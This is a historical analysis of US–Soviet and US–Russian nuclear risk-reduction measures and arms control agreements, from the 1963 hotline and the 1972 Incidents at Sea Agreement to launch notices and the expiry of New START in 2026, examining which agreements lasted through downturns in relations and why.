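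Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages over the hotline between 5 and 10 June. Kosygin started every exchange except one, in which Johnson used the line as its designers had intended. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson told Kosygin about it directly. Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt. But two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the line to warn that Moscow would take the necessary steps, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson answered calmly, Israel halted, and the two leaders ended on friendly terms. Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, useful for threats and for buying time as well as for reassurance. They also think its speed caused trouble, because messages between the leaders moved faster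 than instructions to the Soviet delegation at the UN, where diplomats were doing the actual bargaining.

Nixon used the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. In the downturn it carried mostly warnings. Carter later called his 1979 message to Brezhnev about Afghanistan the sharpest of his presidency, and in 1980 he warned of "serious consequences" if Soviet troops entered Poland, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. Leaders kept using the hotline, so in that sense it passes the downturn test. It is harder to say whether it lowered the risk of war in those years, because leaders could have sent angry messages through an ambassador.

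The two governments agreed in September 1971 to add two satellite circuits to the hotline, and these came into service in January 1978. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could send maps. A secure email link had replaced the older equipment by 2008, and Barack Obama used it to send Moscow a formal protest in 2016.

### The accidents agreement of 1971 and the 1973 pledge to consult

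The SALT delegations set up a working group on nuclear accidents, and its work became the Accidents Measures Agreement. The American secretary of state, William Rogers, and Gromyko signed it on 30 September 1971. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning screens if these could create a risk of war. Both had to give advance notice of missile tests that flew beyond their own territory towards the other country. Most Soviet tests ended in Kamchatka, inside the Soviet Union, so this rule covered few flights.

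Neither government withdrew from the agreement after 1979, and it is still in force. There is little public evidence that either ever used it to warn the other of an accident. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and Brezhnev complained to Carter a few days later. In September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported American missile launches, and Moscow kept that secret for years. Officers on both sides quickly recognised the false alarms, so their governments could argue that there had been no risk of war and so no duty to report. Incident notification is weak in practice because the side that had the incident also decides whether it was serious enough to mention.

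The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War was much vaguer. Brezhnev had wanted the two superpowers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Washington could not agree, because NATO relied on the threat to use them first against a Soviet invasion. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated a weaker text with Gromyko and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed it on 22 June 1973. Each side promised to avoid threatening force in ways that could endanger peace, and to consult urgently if nuclear war seemed possible.

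Four months later Brezhnev hinted that Soviet troops might go to Egypt alone to enforce a ceasefire with Israel. American officials put their forces, including nuclear ones, on worldwide alert before replying. The two governments exchanged messages that night, which could be called consultation, but they had done the same in 1967 without an agreement. The pledge to consult also played no visible part in the crisis over Afghanistan. It remains in force and is the clearest case of a dormant agreement from the period. It set up no office, meeting or routine that could have kept it active.

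### Incidents at Sea

The naval agreement came out of two decades of dangerous encounters. Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018), a review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler, reports that air clashes between 1945 and 1960 killed more than a hundred American and Soviet airmen. Reconnaissance satellites then reduced the need for spy flights, but the Soviet navy was growing, and its small intelligence ships began to follow American fleets. In May 1967, Soviet warships twice collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber making low passes by the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) dates both events to May 1968, but the Walker collisions happened a year earlier.

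In March 1968, Washington proposed talks on incidents at sea. Moscow did not accept until November 1970, the same month a Soviet destroyer shadowing the British carrier Ark Royal collided with it and lost two sailors. John Warner, then under secretary of the US Navy, led the American delegation. The two sides needed only two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, whereas the SALT negotiations took two and a half years. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the quick result to naval staffs who kept practical talks away from politicians.

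Moscow still wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the US Navy wanted rules about conduct. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute argues that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the promise that they could raise the matter again. Moscow also wanted to discuss encounters between aircraft, which Warner's instructions did not cover. *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), a White House memo from November, reports Warner's view that the Soviets would make their final approval depend on a second round and expect some movement on aircraft there. The White House then ordered a study of whether to continue the talks.

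Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed on 25 May 1972. The main rules were these:

- Ships close to each other had to keep clear enough to avoid a collision, and could not manoeuvre in ways that disrupted the other side's formations or its launching of aircraft.
- Ships on surveillance had to keep a safe distance from the vessel they were watching.
- Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
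- Pilots had to approach with caution and could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile firing.

The rules applied only outside territorial waters and did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. During the first year, the two navies also devised a set of signals so that captains without a common language could communicate. In a later US Navy instruction quoted by FAS (2009), "UY2" means that a ship is preparing to conduct missile exercises, and "ZL3" means that the other ship's signal was received but not understood.

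Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and senior officers met once a year, alternately in Moscow and Washington, to review them. Before the first review, in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation not to brag, not to spy and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). That meeting led to a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. The officers at the reviews had often commanded ships in these encounters or soon would, and most of them wanted the games of chicken to stop.

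#### The numbers

The usual evidence that the agreement worked is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo reports these figures, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, but does not explain what counts as an incident. The figures are hard to reconcile with Winkler's book, which, according to Bogart's (2018) review, lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined. At 40 a year, the American and Soviet navies alone would have passed 300 by 1980. The two counts must use very different thresholds, so the 60 per cent drop is at best a rough estimate.

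The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably reduced naval incidents, but the size of its effect is less certain. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to FAS. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war without a serious incident, and Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit. But other changes may also have contributed. American forces left Vietnam, where the fleets had been getting in each other's way, and the early figures come from the warmest years of détente, so the 1980s are a better test.

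#### The downturn

In April 1980, less than four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the landing ship USS Harlan County went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted eight violations by Soviet ships and aircraft within about two weeks. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the annual IncSea review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement breached and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. Cifrino won the argument and the delegation went, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

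The Americans also showed their displeasure by refusing the usual lavish outings beyond Moscow. Their hosts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans had taken the visiting Soviets to New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Soviets saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks themselves stayed cordial. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

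The agreement's hardest test came that September, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the channel the agreement provided. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets then stopped. At the 1984 review, the Soviet officers discussed the episode openly and worked hard to repair confidence. One American delegate, Captain Edward Melanson, thought they valued the agreement partly because it made their navy the only Soviet service that dealt directly with the Americans.

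According to the museum's review, incidents became more frequent in the 1980s, so the agreement did not stop Soviet captains from behaving aggressively. Most of this testimony comes from American officers who took part and were proud of the result. Still, the agreement gave both navies a quick way to stop dangerous behaviour, which they used in the worst year of the downturn. The evidence that it worked under strain is clearer than for any other measure of the period.

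The INCSEA agreement's later record is weaker. The annual reviews stopped after November 2013, a few months before Russia seized Crimea, and resumed in 2015. The 2020 meeting was cancelled because of the pandemic, and the officers met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The two navies do not appear to have announced a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The rules remain in force, but without the reviews the agreement lacks what made it most effective in the 1980s. In February 2026 Washington and Moscow agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue that they had suspended in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). That makes naval reviews easier to resume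 but does not restart them.

### SALT, missile defence and joint science after 1979

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could have 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, with separate ceilings for submarines. The ABM Treaty, signed the same day, limited each side to defending two sites against missiles, and they cut the limit to one in 1974. Delegations under Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov did the detailed work in Helsinki and Vienna, while Kissinger and Dobrynin settled the hardest points in secret.

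When SALT I expired in October 1977, both governments said they would go on respecting it while they negotiated a successor. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan had called it fatally flawed, yet promised in 1982 not to undercut it as long as Moscow did the same. Both navies retired older missile submarines as new ones arrived to stay under the caps, though each government accused the other of violations. Unlike a dormant agreement, which is in force but unused, the caps had no legal force, but the two sides mostly kept to them until Reagan gave them up in 1986.

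The SALT I caps held partly because they constrained neither side much. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) shows that White House staff preparing for the 1972 summit expected critics to complain that the ABM Treaty came with no reduction in the Soviet offensive threat. SALT I let each side put several warheads on each missile, and both did. Since they could expand their arsenals within the caps, they had little reason to break them. Satellites would also have exposed large numbers of extra launchers within months. The ABM Treaty was under more strain. In 1983 Reagan announced a missile defence research programme, and American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Even so, the commission the two governments had set up to handle such complaints kept meeting, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

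Joint science suffered most. In 1972–74 the two governments had signed agreements on space, energy, the environment, medicine and much else. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan announced that Washington would not renew the agreements on energy and on science and technology, and the space agreement also expired in 1982. Work on health and the environment continued at a lower level. But a joint project to locate distress beacons from ships and aircraft by satellite, which American, Soviet, Canadian and French agencies had agreed on in 1979, was growing. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite for the project in June 1982, and the system was helping rescuers within months.

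The table covers the main security agreements and the joint programmes, and omits trade and cultural exchanges.

| Agreement | Class | What happened in 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Arms limit | Both sides complied; inspections continued |
| Hotline, 1963 | Risk-reduction measure | Leaders used it; the two sides upgraded it in 1984 |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Arms limit | Both complied, apart from disputes over drifting debris |
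| Outer Space Treaty, 1967; Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Arms limits | No known violation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Arms limit | Both continued to back it and held regular talks on it |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Risk-reduction measure | In force, with little sign of use |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Arms limit | Moscow broke it in secret on a large scale |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Risk-reduction measure | Annual reviews continued and settled complaints |
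| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Arms limit | Both mostly complied; the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation |
| SALT I, 1972; SALT II, 1979 | Arms limits | Neither was legally in force; both sides mostly kept to them |
| Science, space, health and other programmes, 1972–74 | Joint technical programmes | Several lapsed and others shrank |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Risk-reduction measure | Dormant |
| Limits on underground explosions, 1974 and 1976 | Arms limits | Unratified; both said they would comply |
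| Notice of large army exercises in Europe, 1975 | Risk-reduction measure | Notices continued; Moscow's were sometimes incomplete |
| Satellite search and rescue, 1979 | Joint technical programme | Began work in 1982 |

Whether an agreement was an arms limit or a risk-reduction measure is a poor predictor of whether it lasted. Arms limits lasted better than the repeated-game model suggested, mostly because satellites or seismic stations could check compliance or because the limits banned things neither side much wanted. The exception is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections and which Moscow had strong military reasons to violate. The risk-reduction measures that lasted gave particular officers a regular job, such as testing a hotline or preparing for the next review.

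### How much the lull explains

Most of these agreements date from lulls, but they were often first proposed in tenser periods. Washington suggested naval talks in March 1968, about twenty months before détente began. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, two weeks after the Six-Day War, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, urged Kosygin to accept limits on missile defence. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and aggression was not, but Moscow accepted such limits five years later in the ABM Treaty.

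Détente gave the naval talks a deadline. Washington and Moscow announced the 1972 summit on 12 October 1971, the same week the first round of talks opened. In November the White House had not yet decided whether a second round was worth holding. The summit probably settled that, because both leaders wanted agreements to sign, and the second round ended just before Nixon left for Moscow. If so, the lull brought a four-year-old proposal to signature but might have done nothing for a subject that nobody had prepared.

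Alternatively, growing Soviet strength may have produced both the lull and the agreements. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, told a Senate committee in March 1971 that in a conventional war with the Soviet navy "we would lose", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). A navy that expects to lose has good reason to want rules, and the Soviet navy gained prestige from negotiating as an equal. Rough equality in missiles made SALT possible for similar reasons. But growing Soviet strength cannot explain the hotline, which the two governments agreed to in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. The fright over Cuba explains it better, though the effects of fear and calm are hard to separate that year because the fear produced the calm.

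The 1984 hotline upgrade is the strongest evidence that rivals can reach technical risk-reduction agreements without a lull. Reagan proposed it in May 1983, after a study that Congress had ordered, and talks opened in Moscow that August. About two weeks later, Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner, and in November the Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. The hotline negotiators still met again in January and signed the agreement in July 1984, fourteen months after Reagan's proposal. The original hotline had also taken fourteen months from Washington's formal proposal to signature.

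Upgrading the hotline was easier than negotiating a new agreement because the terminals, crews and daily testing routine already existed. Washington and Moscow signed no wholly new risk-reduction measure between 1980 and 1984, which fits the view that new agreements require a lull. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they joined only one new measure between the summer of 1973 and the end of 1979, while détente officially continued. That was the 1975 arrangement on army exercises, which they negotiated with more than thirty other governments.

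## US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements since 1985

Two of the main risk-reduction measures of the late 1980s began as American proposals in the worst years of the downturn in relations. In November 1982 Reagan suggested that each side warn the other before testing any intercontinental, submarine-launched or land-based intermediate-range ballistic missile. A year later a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner called for staffed crisis centres in both capitals. Moscow would not discuss such steps outside talks on a strategic weapons treaty, the same objection it had raised to the hotline in 1962. In December 1983 those talks stopped too, as Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notification. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and by mid-1988 both proposals had become agreements.

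### Message centres and launch notices

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to study nuclear risk reduction centres, and on 15 September 1987 their governments signed an agreement to set them up. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center opened in the State Department on 1 April 1988, and the Soviets put theirs in the Ministry of Defence.

Nunn and Warner had wanted the centres to host discussions of nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents of nuclear terrorism, but the centres that were set up only exchanged messages required by other agreements. Some American commentators suspected that Reagan's officials had trimmed the plan to limit Congress's influence. But *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping the centres to nuclear matters. Their limited role proved easy to extend, and by its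 tenth anniversary the American centre had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements, including some on chemical and conventional weapons.

The next agreement covered notice of missile launches. Its provisions were part of the draft Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until mid-May 1988, when negotiators removed them, and the foreign ministers signed them separately two weeks later. The six-article agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. It has no end date, and either side can withdraw on 12 months' notice.

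START took three more years. Its rules on sharing telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, lapsed with the treaty in December 2009. New START replaced them with a much smaller exchange, which stopped in 2023. Launch notices would probably have lapsed too if they had remained part of the treaty.

On 12 June 1989 the heads of the two armed forces signed the Dangerous Military Activities agreement, which extended the approach of the 1972 naval agreement to forces on land and in the air. It covers troops or aircraft that stray across a border, lasers that could injure crews, and interference with the other side's command networks. In September the two governments agreed to give each other 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year.

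### How a launch notice travels

Suppose the US Air Force plans to fire an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California into the Pacific. The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes the American end of the process:

1. The military drafts a notice in a fixed format that both countries have agreed, and sends it to the centre electronically.
2. A watch officer checks the format and the treaty terms, and other staff review it.
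3. The centre sends the notice to Moscow, in English, over a dedicated link that runs by satellite and undersea cable.
4. Officers at the Russian centre translate it and pass it on.
5. The notice stays valid for four days, so the Air Force can postpone the launch within that window without sending another.

Russian notices follow the same route in reverse. The American centre must always have a Russian speaker on duty, who translates each message and distributes it to military and intelligence agencies. If a message is urgent, the officer telephones the agencies over a secure line before the written version is ready. Because the layout never changes, a computer can translate some messages. The two centres also test the link every two hours.

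Ministers don't have to approve each message, so a quarrel between leaders doesn't interrupt the traffic unless someone orders it to stop. The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the Pentagon had cut the military's own line to Moscow, Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the US centre to say that the American alert was not directed at Russia.

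In January 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the crews who watched for incoming missiles. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether they were under attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre instead would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the centre belongs to the Ministry of Defence, though the ministry could also have lost the message.

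### The joint centre that never opened

The Norwegian scare added to the case for sharing warning data directly. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that each country would tell the other about missile launches its early-warning systems detected, possibly through a centre where American and Russian officers would work side by side. The two countries tried a version of this arrangement over New Year 2000, when many people feared that the date change would crash warning computers. Russian officers spent a few weeks at a temporary centre in Colorado Springs, watching American warning data alongside American officers.

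On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to staff it around the clock, with 62 Russians in support. They would first share data on launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles, and later on shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. A second memorandum, in December, provided for notices before and after almost every launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket, but neither arrangement ever operated.

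The June memorandum could not be carried out without a further agreement, and negotiators disagreed about funding, taxes and liability for damage. Two governments that badly wanted the centre would probably have settled these disputes. But George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, cared more about missile defence than about joint risk reduction. Russia had promoted the sharing of launch data partly to weaken the case for American missile defences, so it had less to gain once the United States went ahead with them. Russia refused to implement the December memorandum while the United States pursued missile defence with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration reopened the talks during the reset but made little progress, and the two sides gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

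Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest notification agreements last while broad, intrusive systems fail. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections may partly explain this. A country that shares everything its warning satellites detect also shows its rival what those satellites miss, whereas a launch notice reveals little that the rival wouldn't soon detect itself.

NATO and Russia put one shared system into operation. In 2011 they began exchanging air-traffic data between centres in Warsaw and Moscow so that both could spot a hijacked airliner. They had practised with it three times by September 2013. NATO abandoned the project after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

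### Limits on missiles and warheads

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from each side monitored the other. START I, signed in July 1991, cut each side to 6,000 warheads, under its counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union broke up five months later, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the weapons on their territory.

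The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, during a lull in rivalry. Bush had announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw so that it could build missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Moscow had warned in 1991 that a US withdrawal would justify leaving START I. It stayed in START I but renounced START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts that had never entered into force. Relations were good enough that year to survive the withdrawal, and Bush and Putin had signed a short treaty on further cuts three weeks before it took effect.

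Russia complained that the INF Treaty bound only two countries while China, Pakistan and others built the kind of missiles it banned. The former American diplomat Eric Edelman, in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, recounts that the Russian defence minister complained about the treaty to his American counterpart in 2005, and told the next one in 2007 that Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east. Edelman believes that Moscow decided around 2008 to develop one in secret. Washington publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia also suspended its participation in the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and withdrew from it in November 2023.

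START I did better, staying in force through the quarrels over Iraq and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia until it expired on schedule in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, came out of the Obama administration's "reset" of relations with Russia. Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

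#### How New START ended

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that Washington end its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would respect the caps. The United States later stopped sending them too. American officials found no large-scale breach, although Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026).

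New START allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without inspections. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that negotiators had worked overnight on an arrangement to keep observing the limits, but that neither president had approved it. Trump posted the same day that experts should work on a new and "modernized" treaty instead of extending the old one.

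Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Duma on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did. A few days later, Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's senior arms control official below under-secretary level, was asked about a gentlemen's agreement. He replied, "I know of no such agreement", and left the matter with the president, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

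Both governments kept to the SALT I caps after they expired in 1977, but they were then well into negotiating a successor. In 2026 they had no such talks. A cap on warheads is also harder to check from space than a cap on launchers, and many Americans wanted room to respond to China's growing arsenal. Russia's conditional promise may still limit forces for a time, but it gives neither side a way to resolve suspicions about the other.

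New START committed each side not to interfere with the satellites the other used to monitor compliance, and that commitment ended with the treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) points out that officers now have more reason to suspect an attack if a warning satellite stops working.

### Uranium, warheads and plutonium

The joint technical programmes of the 1990s grew from a common fear that weapons and nuclear material would be lost or stolen as the Soviet Union fell apart. Under the most successful, agreed in 1993, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity for years. The sales continued through the Kosovo war of 1999 and the Georgian war of 2008, and the last shipment arrived on schedule in December 2013,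 about three months before Russia annexed Crimea.

Cooperative Threat Reduction began in 1991, when Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for dismantling Soviet weapons. American contractors helped cut up submarines and bombers, secure storage sites and deactivate more than 7,600 warheads across the former Soviet Union. The agreement covering the work in Russia was renewed in June 1999, days after NATO stopped bombing Yugoslavia, and again in 2006. Moscow let it expire in June 2013 and accepted a narrower replacement. At the end of 2014 it told Washington it no longer wanted help securing most of its nuclear material.

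The plutonium agreement of September 2000 had the weakest record. Each side promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, but arguments over method and money delayed its entry into force until 2011, after the two governments had rewritten it during the reset. The United States planned to turn its plutonium into reactor fuel, but the plant ran billions of dollars over budget. When the Obama administration proposed to dilute and bury the material instead, Putin complained that this would be reversible. In October 2016 he suspended the agreement and said he would resume it only if Washington lifted its sanctions and reduced its forces in eastern Europe. Russia formally renounced the agreement in October 2025, before either country had begun large-scale disposal.

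### Two arrangements made in bad times

In September 2015, eighteen months after the annexation of Crimea, Russia began bombing in Syria, where American aircraft were already attacking Islamic State. On 20 October the two militaries signed a memorandum on flight safety, which set rules for pilots and opened a telephone line between commanders on the ground. The Pentagon said Moscow wanted the text kept secret. Russia suspended the memorandum in June 2017, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian jet, but the two sides were soon using it again.

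American and Russian officers could use their military hotline in Syria to pass on warnings, but it could not settle who was responsible for what. In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked a post in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the attackers were not theirs, and American aircraft then killed many of the attackers. The call did at least assure the Americans that they were not bombing the Russian army.

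The second arrangement took even less time to set up. Within about a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American command in Europe and the Russian defence ministry opened a direct line to keep the war from spreading by accident. Apart from test calls, American officers had used it only once by late November, to send a message about Russian attacks near critical infrastructure.

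So rivals can agree on risk-reduction measures quickly in a downturn, at least when their forces are operating close together and could kill each other's crews that day. The data exchange centre lacked that urgency because it was meant to prevent a mistake that both governments thought unlikely in any given year. Neither the Syrian memorandum nor the 2022 line involved a new institution, money or visits to sensitive sites.

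### Which agreements still work

| Agreement | After 2014 | After February 2022 | After 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Working | Working, with far fewer messages from 2023 | Apparently working |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Working | Working | Working, according to Russian officials |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | In force, little public sign of use | Same | Same |
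| Notice of bomber exercises, 1989 | Working | Working | In force, little public evidence |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Never opened | Abandoned | Abandoned |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia in breach; ended 2019 | Ended | Ended |
| START I, 1991 | Expired 2009 | Expired | Expired |
| New START, 2010 | Working; inspections until 2020 | Russia suspended it in 2023 but mostly kept the caps | Expired |
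| Uranium purchase, 1993 | Completed in 2013 | Completed | Completed |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction, 1992 | Most work in Russia ended | Ended | Ended |
| Plutonium disposition, 2000 | Russia suspended it in 2016 | Suspended; renounced in 2025 | Ended |
| Syria flight safety, 2015 | Working, apart from a break in 2017 | In use, with American complaints of breaches | Unclear |
| Ukraine deconfliction line, 2022 | Not yet made | Working, seldom used | Unclear |

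The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) is the best source on the launch notices. It reports that in 2024 Washington was still notifying Russia of missile launches and bomber exercises, and that the department considered both notification agreements in force independently of New START. Russia also warned the United States in November 2024, only about half an hour before it fired the new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, so Moscow evidently found the channel useful beyond its obligations.

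Evidence from after February 2026 is thinner and consists mostly of statements by officials. The day after an American Minuteman III test in March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the 1988 agreement was working, according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026), a Serbian report that relied on the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In August more than 30 governments, including Washington, called on "all relevant countries" to give advance notice of missile launches. Moscow rejected the call and said it was not addressed to Russia, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). This probably meant that Russia already notifies the United States, not that it was retreating from the practice. In November the Congressional Research Service reported that Russian officials had repeated their commitment to launch notices and crisis communication.

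Neither government publishes the notices. Alberque and colleagues infer compliance partly from the lack of accusations. This is better evidence here than it would be for most agreements, because each country's satellites detect the other's launches. A missing notice would be obvious, and the side that didn't receive it would have every reason to complain. But it might complain privately, and some of the State Department's findings are secret. The evidence that the centres are operating is also indirect. Launch notices go through them, so if Ryabkov was right, both had staff on duty in March.

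The centres have outlasted the arms limits that generated most of their work, and they now have much less to do. The American centre received 891 New START messages from Russia in 2022 and sent 1,182. After Russia suspended the treaty, officials told TIME in 2023 that they expected Russia's messages to fall below 10 per cent of the 2019 number.

A notification rule can achieve little if it is rarely used. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to warn each other about dangerous cyber activity through the same centres. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre logged only 26 cyber messages, including messages under a wider European arrangement.

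### Why the measures lasted longer

By 2026, none of the arms limits that the two countries had signed with each other since 1985 remained in force. The risk-reduction measures of 1987–89 did, and at least the launch notices still worked. This difference appeared only after a second, much deeper downturn in relations. START I worked through the poor relations of 2003–08, and New START worked for years after Russia annexed Crimea. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) argues that arms control agreements depend on political conditions and are more likely than not to collapse when tension returns. Those two treaties, and the SALT caps in the early 1980s, suggest that the collapse can take a decade or more.

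The contrast also depends on how the failures of 2000 are classified. The Joint Data Exchange Center fits better among the joint technical programmes than among the risk-reduction measures, because it needed a building, a shared staff and a budget. If it is counted as a risk-reduction measure, then measures failed as well, and earlier in their lives than any of the limits that entered into force. The December 2000 memorandum on launch notices is harder to classify as a joint programme, although it was meant to operate through the same centre.

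Legal form explains some of the record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that neither the hotline nor the centres came from a formal treaty, but neither did Cooperative Threat Reduction or the Joint Data Exchange Center. An end date seems to matter more. New START could not continue past February 2026 without a new agreement, and each renewal of Cooperative Threat Reduction gave Moscow a chance to leave without appearing to break anything. A government that wants to end the 1988 agreement must give a year's notice. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, but they still ended because in each case a government wanted the weapons that the treaty banned.

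Cost is a weaker explanation of which agreements lasted. It fits the notices, which are cheap, and the plutonium plant, which was extremely expensive. But the United States paid for most of the threat reduction work in Russia, and Moscow ended it anyway, probably because it had come to resent the American visitors and its status as an aid recipient. The uranium purchase was the most expensive agreement, yet it ran to completion because every year Russia got the cash it wanted and the United States got the fuel it wanted.

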